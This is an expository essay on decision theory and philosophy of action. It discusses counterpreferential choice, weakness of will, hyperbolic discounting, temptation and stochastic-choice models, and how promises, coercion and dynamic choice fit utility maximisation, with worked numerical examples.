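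Pettit's premise is only that an act serves one of the agent's goals, whereas utility maximisation requires it to serve her goals at least as well as any alternative she knows of. Anna's gift serves her goal of treating Ben decently, but she may still rank keeping the dollar higher overall. To rule this out, Pettit would have to add that the goal an agent acts on always favours the option she ranks highest, which Sen denies. Pettit's objection therefore challenges the idea that someone can act on no goal of her own, but it does not rule out counterpreferential choice.

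### A discovery or a definition

Hausman writes that taking preferences to be total is a modelling choice, not a thesis that economists could test or refute. He contrasts total preferences with "overall" evaluations, which are closer to the everyday meaning of "preference". An overall evaluation covers a great deal, but it can still compete with other influences on choice, such as a moral commitment. An agent can therefore choose against its preferences if "preference" means an overall evaluation, but not if it means a total ranking.

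Hausman and Sen could agree that Anna would like to have the $4, thinks she ought to give, and gives for this reason. They would disagree about which of her attitudes to call her preference. Lehtinen similarly argues that, in the plane example, they agree on what explains the man's behaviour but disagree about how to classify it.

The definition does become testable when economists add further assumptions. According to Hausman, they usually assume that preferences stay largely the same over the period in question and do not depend on which other options are available. A commitment could violate either assumption. Sen's dinner guest violates the second unless an observer treats taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of several. Whether people's commitments fit a stable ranking of reasonably described options is a question about their behaviour, and the answer may vary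 between commitments. Hausman accepts that the model's usefulness depends on how well it explains and predicts.

It is also unclear how strictly he means choice determination. He says the axioms are idealisations with many counterexamples, such as a person who takes a good-enough option although a better one is available. If all influences on choice other than beliefs and constraints work through preferences, that person must have preferred the good-enough option, so the case is not a counterexample. If it is a counterexample, some choices go against preference, and economists ignore them because they are rare or unimportant for their purposes.

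### What a single ranking leaves out

In *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what she should do, and actual choices. He wrote that someone who could not tell these apart would be a bit of a fool.

The "as if" ranking could mislead an economist who infers welfare from choices. Suppose he watches Anna give her dollar, infers that she always prefers to give, and treats this ranking as a measure of her welfare. He would then count the outcome in which Anna gives and Ben keeps as better for her than the one in which both keep. But she has $1 instead of $2, and by assumption she cares only about the money. Hausman avoids this mistake because he does not identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences.

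A single ranking also cannot represent a person's judgements about her own rankings. *Rational Fools* proposes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. Anna can compare her selfish ranking, a sympathetic one and the two "as if" rankings, and conclude that it would be best to act as if she always preferred to give. She can believe this while still wanting the $4. If we record only that she ranks giving first, we cannot distinguish her from someone who enjoys giving and does not want the $4.

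Hausman accepts much of this. He says that total preferences are a very poor model for understanding how people deliberate, and that economists should study how preferences form. He would place the difference between reluctant and happy givers among the causes of their preferences. Sen's defenders want to place it between preference and choice, because a reluctant giver seems to know what she prefers and to decide against it. Lehtinen is unsure that the two views are very far apart in general, but he thinks they really disagree about counterpreferential choice.

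### A promise and a day at the lake

The philosophers Messerli and Reuter tried to test this by experiment. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, a Cognitive Science Society paper, they claim to have found people who choose an option they do not consider best, without being weak-willed in the ordinary sense.

Of 120 people recruited online, 115 gave complete answers. Some participants imagined that they had agreed to help an acquaintance move furniture and household appliances into a new apartment at 10 the next morning. The day is sunny and beautiful, and at 8 some friends invite them to a lake. They can go to the lake and tell the acquaintance they can't come, or help with the move and turn down the friends. Participants rated both options from 0 to 10, "all things considered" and independently of how they would decide, and then said which they would choose. A second group read the same story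 about a colleague instead of an acquaintance, and a control group chose between a beach holiday and a city trip.

In both furniture groups, about 31% of the people who chose to help had rated the lake higher. Each group's pattern of answers differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.013 for both). If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 38 people, so 31% of the helpers would be at most a dozen people per group. Messerli and Reuter say they did not design the study to estimate how common such decisions are.

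One objection is that these participants rated the lake for its pleasures and forgot that cancelling would be unpleasant, or did not count helping people among their ends when they rated it. Messerli and Reuter reply that the description of the lake option mentioned having to cancel. They also ran a second study, with 98 people and no control group, in which they first explained that valuing an option meant weighing everything and reaching an overall judgement. Their example was a week in Europe, with good food and relaxation on one side and jet lag, missing loved ones and a missed work meeting on the other. This time 36.6% of the helpers in the acquaintance group and 26.3% in the colleague group had rated the lake higher.

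The similar results make it less likely that people forgot the bad side of cancelling, but they do not show that people included the promise in their ratings. The holiday example contains no promise, and a participant told to rate the options independently of how she would decide could reasonably leave the promise out, even if it would determine her decision. The choices were also hypothetical. Messerli and Reuter accept that people might behave differently from how they answered, but they know of no reason to expect a systematic difference here. They add that some participants may have adjusted their decisions to seem consistent with the ratings they had just given, in which case the true share of people who decide against their ratings would be higher.

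They conclude that commitments can influence choices directly, as Sen thinks, and not only through preferences. Their argument uses an earlier formulation of Hausman's, on which someone prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything she thinks bears on how much she values them. If the ratings measure this, some of the helpers chose against their preferences. But a total preference includes everything that influences the choice, apart from beliefs and constraints. If the promise led a participant to help, it is part of her total preference even if it didn't affect her rating. Hausman can therefore say that her rating failed to measure her preference, so no result of this kind could prove him wrong.

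The data suggest that the overall evaluations people give can differ from what they say they would do. This fits Hausman's own remark that total preferences differ from how most people think about what determines their choices. It also fits a proposal by the philosopher Joseph Heath, which Messerli and Reuter mention, to score an act by its expected utility plus a separate value for its appropriateness. On Heath's model, the helpers would still be choosing the act with the highest total.

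A further study could at least show whether the participants had left the promise out of their ratings. Messerli and Reuter chose the neutral words "tell my colleague that I cannot come" over "break my promise to my colleague", and they plan to vary the wording. If helpers no longer rated the lake higher once the option mentioned a broken promise, their original ratings were probably incomplete. If they still rated it higher, it would be harder to say that they had overlooked what they owed their colleague.

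## Weakness of will, mistakes and chance

A weak-willed person takes an option she judges worse and, unlike someone who gives up a day at the lake to keep a promise, has no principle to cite for doing so. Philosophers call this weakness of will akrasia, and they have disagreed since Plato about whether it happens. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody continues on one course while believing that a better one is available. People can also take a lower-ranked option by mistake or by chance, and an observer who sees only the choice may be unable to tell whether it came from weakness of will, a mistake or chance.

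### Davidson's three principles

In *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson gives an example of weakness of will that has nothing to do with vice. He imagines relaxing in bed after a hard day and remembering that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might spoil his sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he gets up. He acts against his better judgement, out of duty rather than for pleasure.

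Davidson calls an action incontinent if the agent does it intentionally, believes that he could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. Three principles then seem to conflict:

- **P1.** If an agent wants to do a more than b, and thinks he is free to do either, then he does a if he intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** If an agent judges a better than b, he wants to do a more than b.
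- **P3.** Some actions are incontinent.

The man in bed judges that staying there is better than getting up to brush his teeth. P2 implies that he wants to stay more than he wants to brush, and P1 implies that he stays if he intentionally does either. But he intentionally gets up and brushes his teeth.

Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in his definition of incontinence but not in P2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the difference with the example of someone choosing between holidays in Paris and Peoria. Peoria is better in light of the cost, and Paris is better in light of the food. She can accept both judgements without contradicting herself, because each is conditional on a particular reason. So neither can entail the unconditional judgement that one holiday is better than the other.

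Davidson thinks the same is true of a judgement conditional on every reason the agent considers relevant. The encyclopedia compares this to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may notice that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. The man in bed sees that his reasons, taken together, favour staying there, but he does not conclude unconditionally that staying is better. P2 therefore does not apply to him, and he can want to brush his teeth more than he wants to stay in bed.

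The man who gets up to brush his teeth has not contradicted himself, but Davidson still considers him irrational. He breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. He has a reason to brush his teeth, but in his own judgment he has no adequate reason to do that rather than stay in bed.

### The man who knows he should stop drinking

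Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, described a case that Davidson's solution does not fit. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

Davidson has to say that Sam has not reached the unconditional conclusion that abstaining is better, but Sam seems to have reached it and said so. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) objects that Davidson merely rephrases the problem, and recommends giving up P2. *Akrasia, reasons, and causes* also rejects P2, partly because the strength of someone's motivation to do what he judges best depends on his self-control. The philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that motivation can differ from judgment when a reward seems close, because the reward can then motivate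 people out of proportion to the value they place on it when they reflect.

Davidson expected people to reject P2. He replied that the problem will return as long as some other expression can plausibly replace "wants" in both principles. If we use "assigns a higher utility to", P1 becomes the claim that agents intentionally choose what has the higher utility for them, and P2 the claim that they assign a higher utility to what they judge better. If Sam's case is possible, one of these claims is false. If P2 is false, wine has the higher utility for Sam, and he acts against his judgement but not against his utility function. If P1 is false, abstaining has the higher utility, and he acts against his utility function.

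We can't tell from Sam's evening which description to use. An economist who wants utility to explain choices will give up P2, as Hausman in effect does when he defines preferences as total, but then we can no longer tell from Sam's utilities what he thinks best. Someone who wants Sam's utilities to represent what he thinks he should do will give up P1, and can then no longer use them to predict what he will do.

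Giving up P2 also makes it harder to distinguish weakness from compulsion. If someone's motives can conflict sharply with her judgement, she may find herself doing something that horrifies her, and it is doubtful that she does it freely. Giving up P2 also risks making weakness seem too ordinary. Nobody is puzzled when a person thinks one stone is the roundest on the beach and picks up another. But Sam's drinking is puzzling, which suggests that judgements about what is best have some special connection with action, even if it is weaker than the one P2 claims.

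Some philosophers deny that acting against one's judgement is always irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and sad in the programme, her talents lie elsewhere, and she is very different from the people who thrive there. One day she quits on impulse, still believing she ought to stay. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits most of her other beliefs and desires. If Emily's utilities represent all those desires, she follows them when she quits, and her judgement is mistaken. Philosophers who hold that such action is always irrational answer that ignoring one's own conclusion is a fault in reasoning even when things turn out well.

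### Hare's denial

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that cases like Sam's never happen as described. He started from the premise that value judgements exist to guide conduct. To guide conduct, a judgement has to answer the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought only a command to oneself can do that. Anyone who accepts "I ought to abstain" must therefore accept the command "Let me abstain". But sincerely accepting a command means obeying it when the time comes, if one is physically and psychologically able. So if Sam is able to abstain but drinks, he does not really judge that he ought to abstain.

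Hare's view resembles revealed preference theory, with judgements in place of preferences. He thinks that what a person judges best follows from what they do, given that they were able to act otherwise. This is a stronger claim than that actions are good evidence of what people judge best.

He redescribes apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think they should, like Medea in Euripides' play, whose fury overwhelms her. Others say "I ought to" but mean only that most people would think so. Both happen, but they seem unlikely to cover every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin described helping himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each person. He did not snatch at them or wolf them down, and he wrote that people often give in to temptation calmly and "even with finesse".

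Davidson adds that Hare confuses making a judgement with what the judgement means. Someone could hold that "better" just means "will create more pleasure", and also that anyone who makes this judgement necessarily wants the better thing more. Judging and wanting would then be as closely connected as Hare supposes, but the judgement would be a statement of fact, not a command.

### Holton's broken resolutions

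Richard Holton thinks the debate about weakness of will has wrongly focused on akrasia, which is acting against one's own best judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. Holton would call him akratic but not weak-willed if he never intended to stop, and weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time.

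For Holton, weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. According to a review of his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a resolution is an intention to do something, together with a second intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation comes. He includes "unreasonably" because some resolutions are silly. A man who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see how it feels, is not weak-willed if he becomes terribly thirsty and drinks.

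Weakness of this kind does not require conflict at the time of action. Suppose that on Monday Anna resolves to go to Friday's concert even if she is tired. On Friday she is tired, decides the film would now be better, and goes to that instead. She follows both her ranking and her judgement on Friday. If her change of mind was unreasonable, Holton would call her weak-willed, but Davidson would not call her action incontinent.

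Alison McIntyre, who builds on Holton's account, compares this with a version in which Anna breaks her resolution but still admits that the concert is better. If the only form of irrationality were a conflict between judgement and action, Anna could escape criticism by talking herself into thinking the film was better. McIntyre thinks that when people fail to keep a resolution, it is usually better for them to stay clear-headed about their reasons.

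In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and Joshua May used experiments to study what ordinary people mean by the phrase. They concluded that neither Mele's account nor Holton's earlier one was quite right, and tentatively proposed that several factors affect whether people call someone weak-willed and that no single factor defines the concept.

If "utility" records what the agent wants more when she acts, the positions compare as follows.

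| Position | What the weak-willed agent acts against | Against her present utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Nothing she sincerely judges and is able to follow | No |
| Davidson | A judgement conditional on all her reasons | No |
| Reject P2, keep P1 | An unconditional judgement | No |
| Keep P2, reject P1 | An unconditional judgement and what she wants more | Yes |
| Holton | An earlier resolution | Not necessarily |

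### Rankings that reverse with time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has an explanation of giving in to temptation that needs no gap between ranking and choice. He argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value rises very steeply just before it arrives. A common formula is

value = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the agent is. Let k be 1 per day, and suppose the agent can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The 50 has a value of 50, and the 100 has a value of 100/4 = 25, so the agent takes the 50.

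Ten days earlier, the delays were 10 and 13 days. The smaller reward was then worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one 100/14, or about 7.1, so the agent planned to wait for the 100. Two days before the smaller reward was due, both were worth about 16.7, and after that the smaller one was worth more.

Impatience does not have this effect if a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay, because the ratio between the two rewards' values then never changes. If the loss is 10% a day, the larger reward is worth 2 · 0.9³, or about 1.46, times as much as the smaller one, whether the agent compares them ten days ahead or at the last moment.

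The hyperbolic discounter chooses whatever it ranks highest at the time. That choice conflicts with its earlier ranking, and perhaps with how it will rank the options when it looks back next week. Whether it acted against its utility function therefore depends on which day's function we mean. An agent that foresees the reversal has a reason to bind itself in advance, while it still prefers to wait.

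This could explain much of what people call weakness, including many broken diets. It does not obviously explain Sam, who says while he is drinking that it would be best to stop. A defender of the account could say that Sam is reporting how he will rank the options tomorrow. That may be true of some drinkers, but Sam describes what he thinks now. Davidson's tooth-brusher is even harder to explain. Staying in bed is comfortable immediately and the benefits of brushing come later, so steep discounting should have kept him in bed.

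### Whether will-power is a separate force

Hyperbolic discounters can sometimes resist temptation without binding themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ainslie thinks people do this by treating today's choice as a prediction of what they will choose later, and adopting personal rules. Suppose that once a week, for three weeks, an agent with k = 1 per day chooses between 55 today and 100 tomorrow. If she considers only the first choice, she takes the 55, because 100 tomorrow is worth 100/2 = 50 to her today. But suppose she believes she will repeat today's choice in the following weeks. Taking the smaller reward each time is worth 55 + 55/8 + 55/15, or about 65.5. Waiting each time is worth 50 + 100/9 + 100/16, or about 67.4, so she waits.

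This depends entirely on the belief, and Holton doubts that people are entitled to it. A smoker would have to believe that if she resists this cigarette she will give up for good, and that if she smokes it she never will. But many people give up only after several failed attempts, and she could reasonably expect the next few weeks to be harder than the first day.

Holton also objects that the account gets the experience of resisting temptation wrong. He thinks a smoker would not have to struggle if her desire to quit were simply stronger than her desire to smoke. He proposes that will-power is a separate faculty, which can keep someone to her resolution even when her contrary desires are strong. If he is right, and utility measures the strength of desires, then an agent can act against her utility function by being strong-willed, and a weak-willed smoker who gives in is following hers.

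Holton's evidence is that people who regulate their emotions, attention or thoughts against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. This shows that self-control can be hard work, but two strong conflicting desires might produce the same signs. Holton accepts that choosing from an attractive menu can also feel like a struggle, though he thinks it feels different from self-control. The encyclopedia describes more recent evidence that people with a reputation for self-control may direct their attention so that conflicting desires rarely become strong enough to need resisting.

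### Two selves, or one self under temptation

Some economists represent inner conflict by giving one person two decision-makers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe several such models in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Bernheim and Rangel explain addiction with a "cold" mode that plans and a "hot" mode that responds automatically to cues. Fudenberg and Levine's model has two systems that both maximise utility, one far-sighted and one short-sighted.

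If both systems have utility functions, a choice can go against one and fit the other. The person acts against her utility function only if we identify her with the far-sighted system. A smoker may see herself that way when she throws away a packet of cigarettes, but nothing in the equations makes the far-sighted system more "her" than the other.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 that keeps a single agent and adds a cost of resisting temptation. Each option x has a value u(x), which represents what the agent would choose to commit to, and a temptation value v(x). From a menu M, she chooses the option with the highest u(x) + v(x). The value of the menu to her is

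W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum is over the options in M. The second term is the strength of the greatest temptation on the menu.

Suppose Anna's u is 10 for the concert and 6 for the film, and only the film tempts her. If its temptation value is 3, the film scores 6 + 3 = 9 and the concert scores 10. She goes to the concert, but the effort of resisting the film lowers the value of the menu to 10 − 3 = 7. If the film's temptation value is 5, it scores 11 and she gives in. The menu is then worth 11 − 5 = 6. In both cases she would rather have a menu with only the concert on it, which is worth 10.

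When Anna gives in, she goes against u but maximises u + v. The model therefore represents her conflict but leaves open which function is her utility. Unlike the hyperbolic discounter, she need not have changed her mind, since u ranks the concert first throughout. An economist can test for this kind of temptation by seeing whether she would pay to have the film removed from the menu.

### Trembling hands and noisy choices

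In 1975 the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea of a trembling hand. He supposed that a player who decides on one move has a small probability of making another by mistake, and he let this probability shrink towards zero to find which plans remain sensible when slips are possible. He wanted to rule out plans that rely on threats nobody would want to carry out. Such a threat can seem harmless to the player making it if no one expects to reach the point where it applies, but a slip by the other player might lead there.

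If Anna means to buy a concert ticket but presses the wrong button, she ends up with an option she ranks lower. Her behaviour departs from her utility function, although her decision was consistent with it. This is neither weakness of will nor counterpreferential choice, because she did not intentionally choose the lower-ranked option.

With a simple tremble, Anna is as likely to slip when the stakes are high as when the options are nearly equal. Another common model, the logit rule, makes errors rarer as the difference in utility grows:

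P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔu))

Here Δu is the utility of option A minus that of option B, and λ measures how sensitive the agent's choices are to this difference. When λ is 0, the agent picks each option half the time. As λ grows, it becomes almost certain to pick the higher-ranked option. With λ = 2, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Δu | Probability of the higher-ranked option |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
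| 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.9997 |

An agent with Δu = 1 therefore takes the lower-ranked option about 12% of the time. Anna's 10 and 6 differ by 4, so she would end up at the film about once in 3,000 evenings. (Only the product of λ and Δu affects the result, so someone who sees only these choices cannot tell strong preferences from a steady hand.)

The same formula also describes an agent that never acts against its utility function, even though it chooses the option with the lower u 12% of the time. Suppose the utility of each option varies a little from one occasion to the next, and the agent always takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the variations are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule. The observer's u would then be only the stable part of the agent's utility.

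The formula also fits an agent that randomises on purpose. Suppose it chooses the probability p of taking A so as to maximise

pΔu − (1/λ)[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The second part gives the agent more utility the less predictable its choice is. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = λΔu, which is the logit rule again. So a probability of 0.88 could come from mistakes, changing tastes or a taste for variety, and observing the same choice more times will not show which. It is a separate question whether an agent controls a choice that happens partly by chance.

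### Asking people the same question again

Experimenters have long known that people do not always answer the same question the same way. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions, and about a quarter of the answers changed. Some subjects may have made mistakes, and others may have changed their minds or been close to indifferent.

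Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tried to rule out some of these explanations in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked subjects some questions three times in a row and told them in advance that they would. A subject who answers differently within a minute has probably not forgotten the first answer or developed new tastes. But 71% of subjects gave different answers to at least one of these questions. Subjects rarely changed their answers when one option was clearly better. Some also paid to let a coin toss decide.

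This suggests that many people vary their answers on purpose. If only one of the three answers counts for payment, choosing lottery A twice and lottery B once is like choosing a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. Someone who maximises expected utility never gains by doing this. If A has a utility of 10 and B of 6, the mixture has an expected utility of about 8.7, which is less than choosing A every time. If the two are equal, mixing makes no difference and is not worth paying for. A person who strictly prefers the mixture violates the independence axiom, so, like the people who make Allais's choices, she has no expected utility function to act against. Some subjects may instead have wrongly thought that spreading their answers would improve their chances.

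In *Stable Randomisation* (2023), Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave subjects the same choice 20 times at once, in both games and individual decisions. People who mixed their answers in one kind of task tended to do so in others. This consistency would be surprising if the variation came only from momentary slips, though some people could just be more careless than others.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck looked for mistakes more directly in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked subjects which of several rules, including transitivity and independence, they wanted their choices to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. The subjects then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, the experimenters showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many subjects wanted to follow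 the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

Those subjects' first choices failed to meet a standard they themselves held, so the choices were mistakes by their own standard and not just the experimenter's. But the standard was a rule about how choices should fit together. Someone who endorses independence and then makes Allais's choices has to change one of those choices to satisfy the rule, and the rule does not determine which. Her revised choices may also reflect preferences she formed while thinking about the conflict, rather than ones she already had.

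### Against the inner rational agent

Economists often treat inconsistent choices as distorted signs of a person's true preferences. They try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this picture the "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner trapped in a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions. They argue that we have no good reason to believe in it.

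One of their examples is an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among those who already had the mug and could sell it back. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't show which figure is the true value and which is the mistake.

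Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings but never makes an error of reasoning and has perfect self-control. If careful thought showed that fruit was better, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was displayed. But he may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake and still find that neither is better overall. He could then take whichever was more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

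Infante and colleagues doubt that a fully rational agent must have a complete ranking. They point out that even if it must, SuperReasoner could meet the requirement by making up a preference between cake and fruit, and there is no reason to think that Joe already had that preference.

Infante and colleagues make a similar point about Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. When Savage first saw a version of Allais's problem, he made the choices that violate his own axioms. He then rewrote the lotteries as prizes for 100 numbered tickets and saw that the two problems differed only in the prize for tickets that paid the same whichever lottery he picked. He decided that he would not exchange $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, so he reversed one of his original choices and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he was entitled to settle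 the matter this way, but they deny that his reflections had to lead to the uniquely correct answer.

The same caution applies to the u in the logit rule. An economist can estimate it from Joe's choices and use it to predict them without supposing that Joe has these utilities and keeps failing to act on them. Infante and colleagues do not object to simplifying someone's choices to fit a model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what that person really wanted.

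Infante and colleagues' argument does not rule out mistakes altogether. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who misreads a complicated tariff and overpays has chosen against a preference she really has. The argument also does not show that weakness of will is an illusion. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. His own attempts to stop are evidence of the conflict, so an economist does not have to infer it from inconsistent choices.

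## Constraints, promises and plans

Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking can throw her cigarettes away, promise to pay a friend $100 if she smokes, or resolve not to smoke. Throwing them away removes the option of smoking, at least for the evening, and the $100 makes the option less attractive. A resolution leaves the option as it was, so she may have to turn down a cigarette she would still rather smoke. Moral rules and promises to other people can work in any of these ways.

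### One rule, three models

Suppose Anna has $12 a week to spend on fish at $2 each and loaves at $1 each, and can buy fractions of either. Let her utility be u = xy, where x is the number of fish and y the number of loaves. Her budget constraint is 2x + y ≤ 12. More of either food is better, so she spends everything, which makes y = 12 − 2x and u = 12x − 2x². The derivative, 12 − 4x, is zero when x = 3, so she buys three fish and six loaves, with a utility of 18.

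Now suppose the fish are running out, and everyone in Anna's village has promised to buy no more than two a week. Her utility rises with the number of fish, x, until x reaches 3, so the best she can do while keeping her promise is to buy two fish and eight loaves, for a utility of 16.

One way to model the promise is to delete every basket with more than two fish from her menu. Her utility function stays the same, and she takes the best basket left. Another way is to keep the whole menu and subtract a penalty c from her utility if she buys more than two fish. The best basket that breaks the rule is then worth 18 − c, so she keeps her promise if c is greater than 2. (A penalty of 4 for each fish over the limit would also work, because 4 is the rate at which her utility is rising when x = 2.)

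The promise could also be a reason that overrides her utility function. In that case three fish are still available and she still ranks them first, but she buys two because she promised. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

In all three models, Anna buys two fish and eight loaves. She chooses something she ranks below another available option only in the model where the promise overrides her utility function. Hausman, who takes preferences to be total, would prefer the penalty model.

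### Where the models come apart

The models give different predictions when the stakes change. With $20 to spend, Anna's best basket without the rule is five fish and ten loaves, with a utility of 50. Her best basket within the rule is two fish and sixteen loaves, with a utility of 32. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 10, she keeps it when she has $12 but breaks it when she has $20, because 50 − 10 is more than 32. If baskets with more than two fish are not on her menu, she buys two fish however rich she becomes. If the promise is an overriding reason, we can't predict her choice without knowing how large a gain it can override.

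Risk also makes it harder to treat the rule as a restriction on Anna's menu. Suppose the fishmonger offers her a sealed hamper worth 17 to her, with a probability p of putting her over the limit. If exceeding the limit carries a penalty of 10, she compares 17 − 10p with 16 and buys the hamper if p is below 0.1. If the rule instead removes options from her menu, someone has to decide whether it removes those that only might put her over the limit.

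That decision matters more when the rule is a moral prohibition, such as a ban on killing innocent people. A ban on every act that might kill someone rules out driving to work, while a ban only on acts that are certain to kill permits an act with a 99% chance of killing. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem in 2006 for thresholds in between. Suppose the ban covers acts with more than a 5% chance of killing. It then permits each of two separate acts that carry a 4% chance, but forbids doing both, because together they carry a chance of about 7.8%.

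The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory considers a lexical ranking instead, in which whether an act breaks the rule counts first and everything else matters only in a tie. The entry notes that this also has counterintuitive implications, since very many acts have some small chance of killing an innocent person. No finite penalty c has the same effect, because an agent who maximises expected utility will accept a chance smaller than 1/c of breaking the rule in return for a gain of 1. A lexical ranking therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, and no expected utility function can represent it.

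The models also differ when breaking a rule would prevent others from breaking it. Suppose two of Anna's neighbours are about to exceed the limit, and she can stop them both by buying the last fish, which would be her third. If every breach in the village lowers her utility by 10, her own breach loses her 10 but prevents a loss of 20, so she buys the fish. If a third fish is not on her menu, she can't buy it, and her neighbours break their promises. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what each person may do, rather than as a goal of minimising violations. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing will not kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing two.

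A theorist who prefers penalties can limit them to Anna's own breaches. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A utility function can likewise distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's. But if buying a third fish today would prevent Anna from breaking her promise twice next month, a penalty on her own breaches still favours buying it. To reproduce the side constraint, the theorist has to narrow the penalty to breaches Anna commits today. This describes the outcomes in much more detail than "a promise is broken", but it is less arbitrary than relabelling every option by its menu, because it still predicts what she will do tomorrow.

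### Coercion

A robber points a gun at Anna and demands her wallet. Suppose keeping the wallet and walking away is worth 10 to her, handing it over is worth 8 and dying is worth 0. The robber has removed the first option, so she hands over the wallet, which is the better of the two remaining outcomes. She acted in line with her utility function, and the robber wronged her by changing her options. If she says later that she had no choice, she means that she had no acceptable alternative. If the robber had pulled the wallet from her pocket, she would not have chosen anything.

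A penalty is a better model of the threat if the robber may be bluffing. If he will shoot with probability p, keeping the wallet has an expected utility of 10(1 − p), so Anna hands it over if p is greater than 0.2. An overriding reason could lead an agent to choose an option she ranks lower, as when a bank clerk refuses to open the vault for a robber because she has promised never to do so.

Threats work on people whose choices depend on the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells Derek Parfit's example of a robber who orders a man, Moe, to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children. Moe expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, to prevent them from helping the police. So he makes the rational choice to take a drug that will make him irrational for a short time. He then reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves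 his children and so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on Moe, and the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive.

### Three ways through a decision tree

Moe changed how he would choose a few minutes later. People face milder versions of his problem whenever they can predict that their ranking will change. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes someone who likes to watch a television programme in her coffee break. Before the break, she would most like to watch one episode and then go back to work. After one episode she would rather watch another, and later she wishes she had stopped at one. Thoma gives only the order of her preferences at each time, which these numbers fit:

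| Outcome | Before the break | After one episode | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| One episode | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Two episodes | 2 | 8 | 2 |

She makes at most two choices. First she decides whether to start watching, and if she does, she decides after one episode whether to stop.

A naive chooser picks the path she currently ranks highest and assumes she will follow it. She starts watching because she plans to stop after one episode, but then she prefers a second and watches it. She gets 2 on the ranking she holds before and after the break.

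A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts that she will watch a second episode if she watches the first, so she is choosing between no episodes, worth 5, and two, worth 2, and she leaves the television off.

A resolute chooser plans to watch one episode and keeps to the plan. She gets the 10, but she has to stop after the first episode, when stopping is worth 6 to her and going on is worth 8. She is the only one of the three who chooses against her ranking at the time.

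The economist Robert Strotz studied naive and sophisticated choice in the 1950s, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Under sophisticated choice, the viewer watches no episodes, even though she ranks one episode above none at every time in the table. This happens because she follows her ranking and knows that she will keep following it.

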